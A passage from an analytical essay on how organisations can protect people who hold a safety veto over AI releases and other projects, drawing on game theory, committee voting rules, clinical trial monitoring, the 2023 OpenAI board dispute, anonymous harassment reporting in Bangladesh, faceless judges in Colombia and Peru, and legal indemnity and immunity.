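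The committee's power works the other way round, because a release that leadership wants goes ahead unless the directors act. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board". That could mean that either body can order a delay or that both must agree. If both must agree, a majority of the board can overrule the committee by doing nothing. The company's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether directors could impose a delay against the executives' wishes, because the executives supported that one.

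OpenAI may be moving towards a stricter default for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that it should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration for now. If OpenAI enforced the documentation requirement, a missing document would stop the run, and nobody would have to accuse a colleague of recklessness.

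The US Senate draft would give a veto to someone outside the companies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain advanced models judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of 14 September 2026, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later that month. The White House and leading AI companies instead signed an accord that provides for outside auditors and an independent committee to review their findings, which is weaker than a power to stop a release.

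A right to go to court would give an angry company a legitimate way to contest a refusal, and a judge would consider the government's reasons instead of the official's career prospects. But if the law gave the government a power to block a model instead of requiring its approval, the official would probably be in the same position as Kelsey in 1960. The model would go on sale unless someone in the government signed an objection, against one of the richest companies in the world and perhaps against the president's wishes.

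## Choosing between one veto-holder and a committee

A committee spreads the blame for a refusal, but its members may each wait for someone else to object. This risk depends largely on whether one member has to come forward or the whole committee votes.

### When any one member can block

Suppose several reviewers can each halt a project alone. All of them want somebody to halt it, but whoever does bears the personal cost. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a mathematical game and connected it with the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had described in the 1960s.

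In Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke's version, every player gains 1 if anyone acts, and whoever acts loses *c*. A *c* of 1/5 corresponds to an expected loss *qL* of $10,000 against an *m* of $50,000 in the earlier formula. At that value, a lone holder gets 4/5 by acting and nothing by waiting, so a lone holder always acts.

With *n* members, each can hope to get the full 1 by waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, all members act with the same probability and none could do better by changing it, so acting and waiting must be equally good. Acting brings 1 − *c* for certain. Waiting brings 1 unless the other *n* − 1 members wait too. If each member waits with probability *w*, then

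1 − *c* = 1 − *w*^(*n* − 1)

which gives *w* = *c*^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* members wait is *w*^*n*, or *c*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

| Members who can each block | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

*Let George Do It* notes that larger groups are generally more likely to end up with no volunteer. Adding members doesn't make them better off either, because each still expects 4/5, the same as a lone holder. The cost of acting matters more than the number of members. In a group of five, nobody acts 42% of the time if acting costs half of the gain instead of a fifth, and 6% of the time if it costs a tenth. A committee of this kind therefore needs protection from retaliation as much as a single holder does.

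The game also has equilibria in which one particular member always acts and the others always wait. An organisation can bring this about by putting one person on duty, with the others as backup. The person on duty then bears all the personal cost, though a rota would share it over time.

Real committees differ from the model in ways that probably help. Members can talk, and someone who sees that nobody has acted can still step in. The model predicts that larger groups fail more often, but experiments have not confirmed this. The cost of objecting may also fall when several people object together. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost that falls steeply with each extra volunteer. A larger group can then be more likely to act if the initial cost is low enough.

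### Putting the question to a vote

A joint vote removes most of the problem. Suppose five members vote, three votes are enough to block, and any retaliation falls on all five equally because outsiders treat the result as the committee's decision. A member's vote then changes the result and the cost of retaliation only if the other four split evenly. In that case, voting to block brings the member 1 minus that cost, compared with nothing for voting to approve. A member who thinks the project is unsafe therefore has no reason to leave the objection to somebody else.

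This no longer works if the company punishes only those who voted to block. If a member considers the punishment a fifth as bad as failing to block, voting to block is worthwhile only if that vote has more than a 20% chance of being decisive, which happens when the other four split two–two. A member who thinks each of the others has an even chance of voting to block will vote to block too, because the chance of a split is 37.5%. If the member thinks each of them has a 90% chance of voting to block, the chance of a split is only 5%, and the member can safely leave the matter to them. If the member thinks each has a 10% chance, the chance of a split is also 5%, and the member gives up because blocking looks hopeless.

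Somebody also has to call the vote, which can bring back the volunteer's dilemma. A rule requiring a vote on every project on a fixed date avoids this, but it does not make members read the file, and each may hope that a more diligent colleague has.

The number of votes needed to block a product matters a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five members independently recognises an unsafe product 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time.

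| Votes needed to approve | Votes needed to block | Unsafe products blocked | Safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 4 | 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 68% | 1% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | Almost none |

Requiring unanimous approval makes blocking easiest, but it stops many safe products and can leave one person as the only objector. If blocking takes two votes, the other members can outvote a lone objector, but at least two people support every block. This committee also judges both safe and unsafe products more accurately than a single reviewer of the same ability. The advantage will be smaller in practice, because people who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes.

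The rule should also specify how absences are counted. A member's absence makes approval harder if approval needs four votes out of five, but it makes blocking harder if blocking needs three votes. In the second case, a manager who wants the project to go ahead has a reason to schedule the meeting while the most sceptical member is on holiday.

### Committees that care about their reputation

Committee members may worry about their careers even when nobody threatens them. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that a young, career-minded bank president with a family to feed tended to oppose the Federal Reserve's governors more moderately. *On committees of experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) studies committees whose members want to make a good decision but also want to look competent.

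In Visser and Swank's 2005 draft, a project that looks slightly bad beforehand goes ahead only if both committee members approve it. Competent members always judge the project correctly, so two competent members always agree, while incompetent members guess. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one member is guessing, which gives both members, including the one who lost the argument, a reason to present a united front. The draft cites a finding that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

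Maintaining a united front gives committee members who wanted to approve a reason to defend a refusal, so the company can't easily play them off against the objectors. But it also gives members who saw a danger a reason to keep quiet about it after an approval.

Reputation can also change the decision. Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50% chance of being competent, and outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right. If both members follow their honest judgement, approval means they agreed, so outsiders should raise their estimate of the chance that a given member is competent to 60%. A rejection may have come from disagreement, so it should lower that estimate to 45%. A member who cares enough about this difference will approve even when the two disagree.

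If the project looks good beforehand, the effect reverses, and the members look competent by making the surprising decision to block it. Most products that reach a final safety review probably do look good beforehand, because the people who built them expect approval. The model would then predict too many refusals. But it covers only a reputation for competence. A member whose next employer wants quick approvals has a different reputation to protect, and nobody in the model punishes a correct refusal.

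In both cases, Visser and Swank would give the deciding vote to the member who cares least about reputation, as long as members report their views honestly. When a project looks bad beforehand, requiring unanimous approval does this automatically, because that member is the hardest to persuade. The choice is harder if members can distort their reports. If two of five members care little about reputation and three care a lot, unanimity leads the three to exaggerate the project's benefits. The other two ignore them, so the decision uses only what two people know. If three votes are enough to approve, the decision uses what three people know, but one of the members who care a lot about reputation has the deciding vote.

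*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) finds, by contrast, that when votes are secret and a reform needs a supermajority, members worried about their careers vote against it more often, which makes approval even harder. Publishing the votes removes this effect. A plausible explanation is that a mistaken approval implicates nearly every member, while a rejection leaves doubt about who voted to reject.

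Levy's result suggests that blocking is easiest when votes are secret and the bar for approval is high. Visser and Swank's suggests that a high bar can make approval more attractive, because approval then shows that the members agreed. Since the theories conflict, it would be unwise to count on reputation to make a committee cautious, and changing the number of votes needed to block has a more predictable effect.

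Publishing more of a committee's work may not reveal what its members really think. Swank, Swank and Visser (2008) argue in *How Committees of Experts Interact with the Outside World* that committees forced to become transparent will meet privately beforehand.

### How clinical trials do it

Clinical trials have used committees for this kind of decision for decades. A data monitoring committee, made up mostly of clinicians with at least one statistician, reviews a trial's results as they come in. An advisory group proposed such committees to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, arguing that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its results.

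The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes current practice. It is non-binding, and in July 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft to replace guidance from 2006. US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm.

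The committee is often the only group that sees the results separated by treatment. If 30 people in a trial of older patients have had heart attacks, the company running the trial can't tell whether its drug is responsible. The committee can see that, say, 24 of the 30 were taking the drug. It discusses these comparisons in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared the data. It then recommends that the company or other sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

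The sponsor makes the final decision, so the committee doesn't strictly have a safety veto, but ignoring its recommendation to stop would still be risky. The FDA asks sponsors to report all safety-related recommendations, and it can request the committee's records after the trial ends.

In a clinical trial, a recommendation to stop rarely comes from one person. The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient joins, that sets when the committee meets and what it will analyse. The trial's statistical plan can also set criteria for stopping early, which usually require less evidence of harm than of benefit. Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, so a meeting doesn't suggest that anyone has raised an alarm. When the committee does recommend stopping, it gives the sponsor a collective recommendation and only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

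The members also have less to lose than a company's own engineers. Apart from their fee, they should have no ongoing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors. But the sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally chooses them, so a member who enjoys the work may still want to be chosen again.

Two trials of the painkiller Vioxx suggest how much it can matter who sits on a safety panel. According to NPR's *Q&A* (2006), members of the panel for a 1999 study may have had conflicts of interest that kept them from putting patients first. The panel for a 2004 study stopped it as soon as evidence of heart problems appeared, and Vioxx came off the market worldwide. The later panel may also have had clearer evidence, so the contrast doesn't prove that independence explains the different outcomes.

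Legal protection for committee members is less developed than the rest of the committee's design. DeMets, Fleming and colleagues (2004), in *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members*, warned that members may be legally liable for their actions. In company trials, members usually signed an agreement, but its indemnity clause sometimes protected only the sponsor, so a member sued by an injured patient could have to pay for their own defence. In government trials, members typically signed no agreement. DeMets and colleagues proposed wording to protect members and wanted it in every charter and consulting agreement. The FDA's 2024 draft lists the minimum contents of a charter in some detail, including how minutes are handled, but does not list indemnity.

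### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A data monitoring committee deals with one trial, and its members have careers elsewhere. By contrast, the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023 confronted the head of the company they oversaw. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to remove Altman, but he was back within five days.

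This was only partly a safety veto, because the directors removed the chief executive rather than blocking a product. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their stated reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". But candour affects safety, since a board can't stop an unsafe release if the chief executive misleads it about the risks.

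The four directors who voted to remove Altman fared very differently, so the vote alone doesn't explain what each of them lost. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, but neither worked for OpenAI. Sutskever had far more at stake as a co-founder and the chief scientist. He also lost his seat, then left OpenAI in May 2024 and started his own AI company. D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on the new board.

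At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", CBS News reported. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided in her. His delay looks a little like a volunteer's dilemma, although he may have been gathering evidence or waiting until he had enough votes.

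The testimony also clarified the link to safety. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. McCauley testified that the directors had serious doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also said they had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Altman said he disagreed with testimony from Murati and three of the directors that he had lied or misled people, according to The Mendocino Voice.

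A secret ballot would not have protected the directors. A majority of the six-member board was four, and Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to have voted for the removal, so anyone could infer that the other four had. Acting together also gave the directors little protection against pressure from outside the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, made plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever also signed the employees' letter and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

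California Insider reported that Altman has conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. A committee can make it harder to single out one member, but it offers its members little protection if the people they have stopped can get most of them replaced.

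The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Do numbers protect staff who sign a letter?

The employees who supported Altman had little to fear from the board. It could not have fired 700 people without losing the company, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Because there were so many of them, they were able to threaten the directors who had used their formal power to remove him.

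*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, had even more signatures. It launched with 1,134, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later listed 1,171 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

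The letter is a poor test of whether acting as a group protects people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the head of the company. The wording was also mild enough for executives of rival companies to accept, and a letter demanding an immediate halt would probably have had far fewer signatures.

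Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described a deadly race that no company or country was willing to stop on its own. Only 76 of the 1,171 signers left a comment. Some of the others may have been cautious, but writing a comment also takes more effort than adding a name.

Having more signers should reduce each person's risk somewhat, even when their employer is hostile. If a company is prepared to punish ten people and picks them at random, each of 20 signers has a 50% chance of punishment, while each of 1,134 has a chance of less than 1%. But managers don't pick at random, and are more likely to punish the organisers or people they can easily replace. The first person to sign is also exposed alone, though organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the names private until enough people have joined.

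How hard the signers are to replace may matter more than how many there are. If 15 of the 20 engineers who can run a company's largest training jobs refuse to continue until someone fixes a fault, the company can't fire them without stopping the work. A thousand signers in less critical roles may each have less protection.

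## Deciding who may know who refused

Joining a group offers little protection if a manager can still pick out individual members. An organisation can instead try to hide who refused, either through anonymity, where nobody knows who it was, or through confidentiality, where a few people know and must not tell. Confidentiality protects the person only as long as those few people keep quiet.

Which design a veto-holder needs depends on whom they have reason to fear.

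| Who should not know | What they could do to the holder | How they may find out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The project's managers | Dismiss them, mark them down, give them dull work | They know who reviewed the project and how each person argues |
| The public | Abuse them, campaign against them, sue them | Leaks, hearings, court papers |
| Future employers | Decline to hire them | References and industry gossip |

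Confidentiality can work fairly well at keeping a refuser's name from the public and future employers. An agency can issue a refusal in its own name while a few of its officials know who wrote it. The US patent office, by contrast, names examiners on its letters. Hiding the name from the project's managers is much harder, and they can often do the refuser the most damage.

Secrecy can also protect against bribes, because a company that can't tell who refused can't tell whom to reward for giving in. This protection fails if a veto holder can prove they gave in, for example by showing the company a copy of the signed form.

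### Why managers can often guess

More than a third of the employees who exposed large US frauds stayed unnamed, but a project manager trying to work out who refused usually has far fewer people to consider. If three people could have refused and the manager knows nothing else, there is a one in three chance that it was any particular one of them. If one of them has refused three times as often as each of the others, the chance that it was that person rises to 60%. If two panels with only one member in common both refuse, the manager also has reason to suspect that member.

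Secret ballots have the same weakness. If a five-member committee votes three to two against a project, anyone who learns the count can infer a 60% chance that any given member voted against it. If the vote is unanimous, they know how every member voted.

The technical reasons given for a refusal further narrow the list of people who could have made it. If a panel has only one structural engineer, an objection about metal fatigue probably came from that person. Colleagues may also recognise a favourite phrase, or remember who asked about the same part last month.

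In the earlier example, refusing cost the holder $80,000 on average. If the manager punishes one of three suspects at random, the holder's expected loss falls to about $27,000, but two colleagues who approved the project face the same risk. If the manager cancels the whole team's bonus instead, hiding the holder's name achieves nothing.

Hiding refusals also requires hiding approvals, since otherwise a missing signature shows who refused. Hiding approvals could lower *m*, the cost of approving, from 50,000 dollars to 20,000, just as counting silence as approval could. The holder would then still approve the unsafe project, even though anonymity has reduced the danger of refusing by two thirds.

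### Recording refusals that nobody made

Keeping an objector's name secret may not help if the response to the objection reveals who made it. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) analyse a game in which an authority relies on a potential whistleblower to know when to intervene against a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer can infer from the intervention that somebody talked. An authority that responds too readily to reports can therefore stop receiving them.

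The proposed remedy is to make the response deliberately unreliable as evidence of who objected. For a panel of reviewers, a computer could record some objections that nobody made, and everyone would know that it does so.

Suppose 10 out of 100 reviewers truly object. The computer keeps those 10 objections and also records 20% of the other 90 reviewers as objecting, which adds 18. Of the 28 recorded objectors, 10 truly objected, or about 36%. A manager who wanted to punish all 10 would have to punish 28 people, including 18 who had approved the project.

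The organisation can still work out what share of people objected. It subtracts the 20% that the computer would add from the recorded 28% and divides the result by 80%, which gives 10%. Reviewers also have less reason to keep quiet, because a reviewer who approves may appear as an objector anyway.

The protection weakens as true objections become more common. If 50 of 100 reviewers object, the computer adds only 10 other names, so 83% of the recorded objectors really did object. Reviewers would have the least protection when a project is so obviously unsafe that most of them object.

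### The test in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested randomly altered records at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, answered in the ordinary way. The others were told that the system would keep every "yes" but change some "no" answers to "yes". It changed 20% of the "no" answers.

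| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random records |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports rose by 45% for threats, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. These figures are estimates of what workers meant to report, after removing the answers that the computer changed. The increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because hardly anyone reported them when asked directly.

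Boudreau and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of reassuring workers. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither had a clear effect on its own, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The company had supplied the workers' telephone numbers, so leaving out the team may not have convinced them that their answers were untraceable.

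Confusion explains little of the increase. About 9% of the workers who heard about the random records got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted these workers as having answered "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The method also did not change how workers answered a later sensitive question about leave requests, which was put to everyone in the ordinary way. The workers therefore seem to have responded to the specific protection rather than to a general feeling that the survey was safe.

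An older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, leaves the randomising to the respondent. In one version, people privately roll a die, answer "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. Frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Having a computer change the answers avoids this problem, but people must then trust whoever runs the computer.

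The experiment measured willingness to report, so it can't show whether random records reduce retaliation. It also doesn't establish that the extra reports were true, though false reports seem unlikely when reporting carries such stigma.

### Why a veto is harder to disguise

When some complaints were recorded at random, 7.7% of the Bangladeshi workers reported sexual harassment, so only about 29% of recorded complaints were real. Such records are enough to show a company that it has a problem, and perhaps to justify training for supervisors, but hardly enough to justify dismissing a supervisor.

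A safety veto has to determine whether one particular project goes ahead. If the computer's refusals don't stop projects, managers can identify the reviewers' real refusals by watching which projects stop. If the computer's refusals do stop projects, they will also block many that reviewers consider safe. When five reviewers must all approve and the computer turns a fifth of approvals into refusals, it will block 67% of the projects that all five consider safe.

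A refusal must also include reasons, and the computer has none. Invented reasons would send engineers looking for faults that nobody had found, and the engineers would soon stop taking real objections seriously.

Random selection could work better one step earlier. Reviewers could privately flag files for a second examination, and a computer could add a random fifth of the unflagged files. If reviewers flagged 10 files in 100, 28 would get a second examination, and a manager couldn't tell whether anyone had objected to a particular one. The organisation would pay for 18 extra examinations instead of losing 18 good projects. The second examiner would still have to refuse openly, so the job should go to someone the managers can't easily hurt, such as an outside expert.

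The computer should select each file independently. If managers know that it always adds exactly one file in every five, and they see two of the five go for a second examination, they can be sure that somebody flagged at least one of them. Boudreau and colleagues had the system preselect two in every ten answers to get more precise totals, and they acknowledge that this gives people less protection if the data leak.

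### Faceless judges in Colombia and Peru

Colombia and Peru hid the names of judges in the 1990s to protect them from murder. In the mid-1980s, Colombian drug lords tried to force the government to cancel its extradition agreements with the United States. Dozens of judges and prosecutors who refused bribes suffered intimidation, assault or assassination, according to Nagle's *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (2000). The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* (1999) reports that 278 judges and magistrates were killed between 1979 and 1991.

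In Colombia's special courts for terrorism, rebellion and drug cases, judges questioned defendants through one-way glass, with their voices distorted, and signed rulings with a number. Peru introduced a similar system in 1992 for people accused of terrorism or treason. Whoever appointed and paid these judges had to know who they were, so the judges had confidentiality rather than anonymity. In Peru, revealing a judge's name carried a prison sentence of five to seven years.

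Colombia's chief prosecutor said in 1999 that nobody had murdered a faceless judge since 1991. Secrecy was not the judges' only protection, though. One senior judge told the Associated Press, in a story printed by the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, that he had once had 18 bodyguards, and he still travelled in an armoured car. The big drug cartels had also collapsed by then. Judicial work in Colombia remained dangerous, however. Param Cumaraswamy, the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported that 26 jurists around the world died for doing their jobs in 1996, half of them Colombian. Secrecy may well have saved lives, but nobody can say how many, partly because *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia* (Cumaraswamy, 1998) does not separate faceless judges from other jurists.

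The Peruvian judges had less faith in the system. They told the United Nations (1998) that people could easily discover who they were, especially in small towns, and that they did not feel protected. A prison sentence for leaking a name doesn't stop people from guessing it. The UN report also argued that the secrecy was unnecessary because terrorists had not targeted judges between 1992 and 1997. This argument is weak on its own, since a system that worked would also have prevented attacks. But if the judges were as easy to identify as they said, secrecy probably wasn't what kept them safe.

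Even less is known about the effect on convictions. Cumaraswamy found no reliable record of the outcomes of the roughly 30,000 cases in Colombia's faceless courts. In Peru, faceless military courts handled the cases of more than 1,600 civilians between August 1992 and November 1997 and sentenced 1,067 of them. Many convictions there were wrong. The government set up a commission to find innocent people whom the courts had charged or convicted. By the time of the UN report, 309 people had gone free, and the commission still had to evaluate 1,742 of the 2,464 petitions it had received.

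Secrecy was only one possible cause of these mistakes. Judges also relied heavily on police evidence, and the law allowed ten days for a treason trial. In one treason case, the defence lawyers had 30 minutes to read the file. Amnesty International's *Peru* (1997) described ending the faceless system as only one step towards fair trials.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 on that treason case, in which Peru had convicted four Chileans. It objected mainly that the military courts were not independent or impartial, since the armed forces were judging people they were also fighting. It added that defendants could not assess the competence of judges whose identities they did not know, and that the law did not let those judges withdraw from a case. Cumaraswamy made a related point about Colombia, where nobody could check whether a hidden judge had an improper motive.

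Colombia hid witnesses as well, which made abuse easier. In a case against 12 members of an oil workers' union, investigators found that the authorities had presented the same informant as more than one witness. The courts also tried people other than the drug lords they were meant for. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* reports a complaint that powerful criminals could avoid these courts while peasants from war zones often ended up in them.

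These objections are less serious for a safety veto, because a company that can't sell a product loses money rather than its liberty. But the company can still reasonably want to know that the reviewer is competent and doesn't own shares in a competitor. Confidentiality lets someone outside the project check this without telling the company who the reviewer is, but true anonymity rules out the check because nobody knows who the reviewer is.

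### The price of secrecy

An engineer who wants to correct a fault often needs to ask the reviewer who objected what fix they would accept. If the reviewer is anonymous, an intermediary has to carry every question and answer, which makes the delay longer and the managers angrier.

Anonymity may also weaken the reasons given for a refusal. A reviewer may leave out details that would support the objection for fear of being identified. A reviewer who never has to defend a refusal in person can also be careless, or refuse out of a grudge against the project's manager.

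Secrecy removes any credit for being right (*g* in the formula). Kelsey could not have received a presidential award if nobody had known that she was the one who refused. For most veto holders this is a small loss, since nobody sees the accidents they prevent anyway. But secrecy would also make it hard for a reviewer who is often right to build a reputation that makes managers listen.

### Partial secrecy

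Publishing the reasons without the name lets other experts check the argument and the project's engineers address it. A colleague can rewrite the objection in a standard form to disguise the objector's style, but this won't hide which speciality it came from. Withholding the name therefore protects the objector mainly from strangers and future employers.

Releasing names after a delay helps if the anger fades. If waiting three years reduced the chance of punishment from 80% to 30%, a veto holder with 100,000 dollars to lose would expect to lose 30,000 and would refuse as long as *m* stayed at 50,000. To keep *m* that high, the organisation could seal the names of everyone who approved or refused and let investigators open the record early after an accident. A short delay may not be enough, because audit partners who issued adverse opinions had less attractive clients for at least three years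 afterwards.

Some enemies wait much longer to retaliate. The Colombian judges' secrecy was due to expire in June 1999, and the plan was to reveal the names of the 57 protected jurists but not which cases they had decided. The senior judge still feared revenge from young hired killers he had sent to prison. Ten days before the deadline, the New York Times' *Secretive Colombian Courts Survive Protests Over Rights* (1999) reported that the government was moving to extend the system. An organisation that promises to release names on a set date should expect similar pressure to change the date.

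Another option is to keep an objection sealed until a second person lodges one, so that nobody has to object alone. Judging by the Bangladeshi data, this could suppress many valid complaints. In teams where at least one worker reported harassment, the chance that another did too was between 8% and 17%, depending on the type of harassment. The calculation covered only about seven workers per team, so the true chance was probably higher. The option is clearly dangerous for safety vetoes, because sometimes only one specialist can see the fault.

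For a panel, a single spokesperson may be the best compromise. The panel agrees on the reasons, and the spokesperson presents them and answers questions without revealing how anyone voted. Managers then have someone to argue with, and the other members have some protection, at least when the vote wasn't unanimous. But much of the anger will fall on the spokesperson, so the job should go to someone with an independent career or close to retirement, not to the most junior engineer.

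## Paying for legal defence and lost income

When a reviewer can't stay anonymous, the organisation can still lower *L*, the loss from punishment, by paying for part of the harm. The usual instruments each cover a different part of that loss.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Lawyers' fees and damages | Lost salary, and often the wait for the money |
| Liability insurance | The same costs if the organisation can't or won't pay | Lost salary, and often lawsuits by the employer |
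| Immunity | Most lawsuits, and sometimes prosecutions | Dismissal, abuse and smears |
| Guaranteed severance | Salary while looking for work | Milder punishments and long unemployment |
| Vested pay that nobody can withdraw | Shares and bonuses already earned | Future shares and bonuses |
| Cash award | Any loss, up to the size of the award | The years before the award arrives |

### Indemnity

An indemnity helps most if the holder can draw on it as soon as they are sued. Kosovo's central bank was legally required to cover its employees' legal costs unless they were guilty of intentional wrongdoing or gross neglect. *Legal Protection*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Khan, 2018), reports that in practice employees paid for their own defence until a court finally cleared them. Even then, the bank could dispute the bill and pay nothing until a court ordered it to.

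Suppose a supervisor earns 60,000 dollars a year and faces a lawsuit that costs 150,000 over four years (invented figures). The indemnity eventually covers the whole loss, but until then the supervisor has to find more than 60% of their salary each year. Someone who can't borrow that much has good reason to approve rather than veto, to avoid the lawsuit.

The Philippine central bank can pay an employee's legal costs in advance if the employee promises to repay the money if the bank's Monetary Board decides they weren't entitled to it. If the case settles, the bank pays only if outside lawyers advise that the employee committed no negligence or misconduct. Advance payment means the employee doesn't have to find the cash during the case, but an employee who has annoyed the board by refusing something then depends on its goodwill. It would be safer to let someone outside the bank decide about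 repayment.

The Dominican Republic comes closest to indemnifying a veto-holder. Its law bans the central bank from financing public and private entities, and the authorities pay the legal costs of staff whom they dismissed or punished for refusing to break the ban. Staff qualify only if they challenged the matter before the competent authorities. They remain covered after they leave, which matters because people can sue years after a decision.

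An indemnity also has to name the right person. Some clinical trial monitors signed contracts whose indemnity clauses protected only the sponsor.

### Liability insurance

An indemnity may be worthless if the organisation goes bankrupt, and new managers may try to avoid honouring it. Companies therefore commonly buy liability insurance for their directors and senior officers. A more junior veto-holder should check whether the policy covers them.

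Directors' and officers' liability policies usually cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, whenever the decision was made. A reviewer who leaves in 2027 and is sued in 2029 needs cover that is still in force in 2029. The people insured tend to share one limit, and their lawyers' fees count towards it. If the limit is 10 million dollars and the directors spend 9 million defending themselves after an accident, 1 million remains for everybody else. Many policies also exclude lawsuits by the company against its own officers, the kind of lawsuit a veto-holder may fear.

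### Immunity and the quality of the courts

Immunity prevents a lawsuit from succeeding, so the official pays no damages, but it protects dishonest officials as well as honest ones. Dal Bó and colleagues included both effects in an extension of their model of bribes and threats.

In this version the threat is a malicious lawsuit, which would cost the official *p*. The courts catch a share θ of officials who take bribes and throw out the same share of malicious lawsuits, so a higher θ means better courts. Officials who take a bribe *b* bear a moral cost *k*, and if caught they lose the bribe and their salary *w*. Immunity *i*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), reduces both the chance of being caught and the harm from a malicious lawsuit.

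An official who yields can expect

(*w* + *b*)[1 − θ(1 − *i*)] − *k*

and one who refuses can expect

*w* − (1 − *i*)(1 − θ)*p*

The smallest bribe that works makes the two equal. Suppose the salary is 100, the moral cost is 10 and a malicious lawsuit would cost the official 20.

| Courts | Smallest bribe without immunity | Smallest bribe with complete immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 10%) | About 2 | 10 |
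| Good (θ = 50%) | 100 | 10 |

Where courts are weak, an honest official expects to lose 18 to a malicious lawsuit, while a corrupt one will probably go unpunished. A tiny bribe is therefore enough to corrupt an official, and immunity raises the bribe needed. Where courts are good, a corrupt official loses everything half the time, and immunity removes that risk.

With these figures, immunity reduces corruption only if θ is below about 15%. If a lawsuit could cost the official 100 instead of 20, the limit rises to about 48%. Immunity may therefore be worth having even with mediocre courts if a single lawsuit could ruin someone. Immunity also makes the post more attractive. An official under pressure expects 82 without immunity where courts are weak and 90 where they are good, but the full salary of 100 with complete immunity. A country with good courts may therefore have to choose between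 attracting abler officials and reducing corruption.

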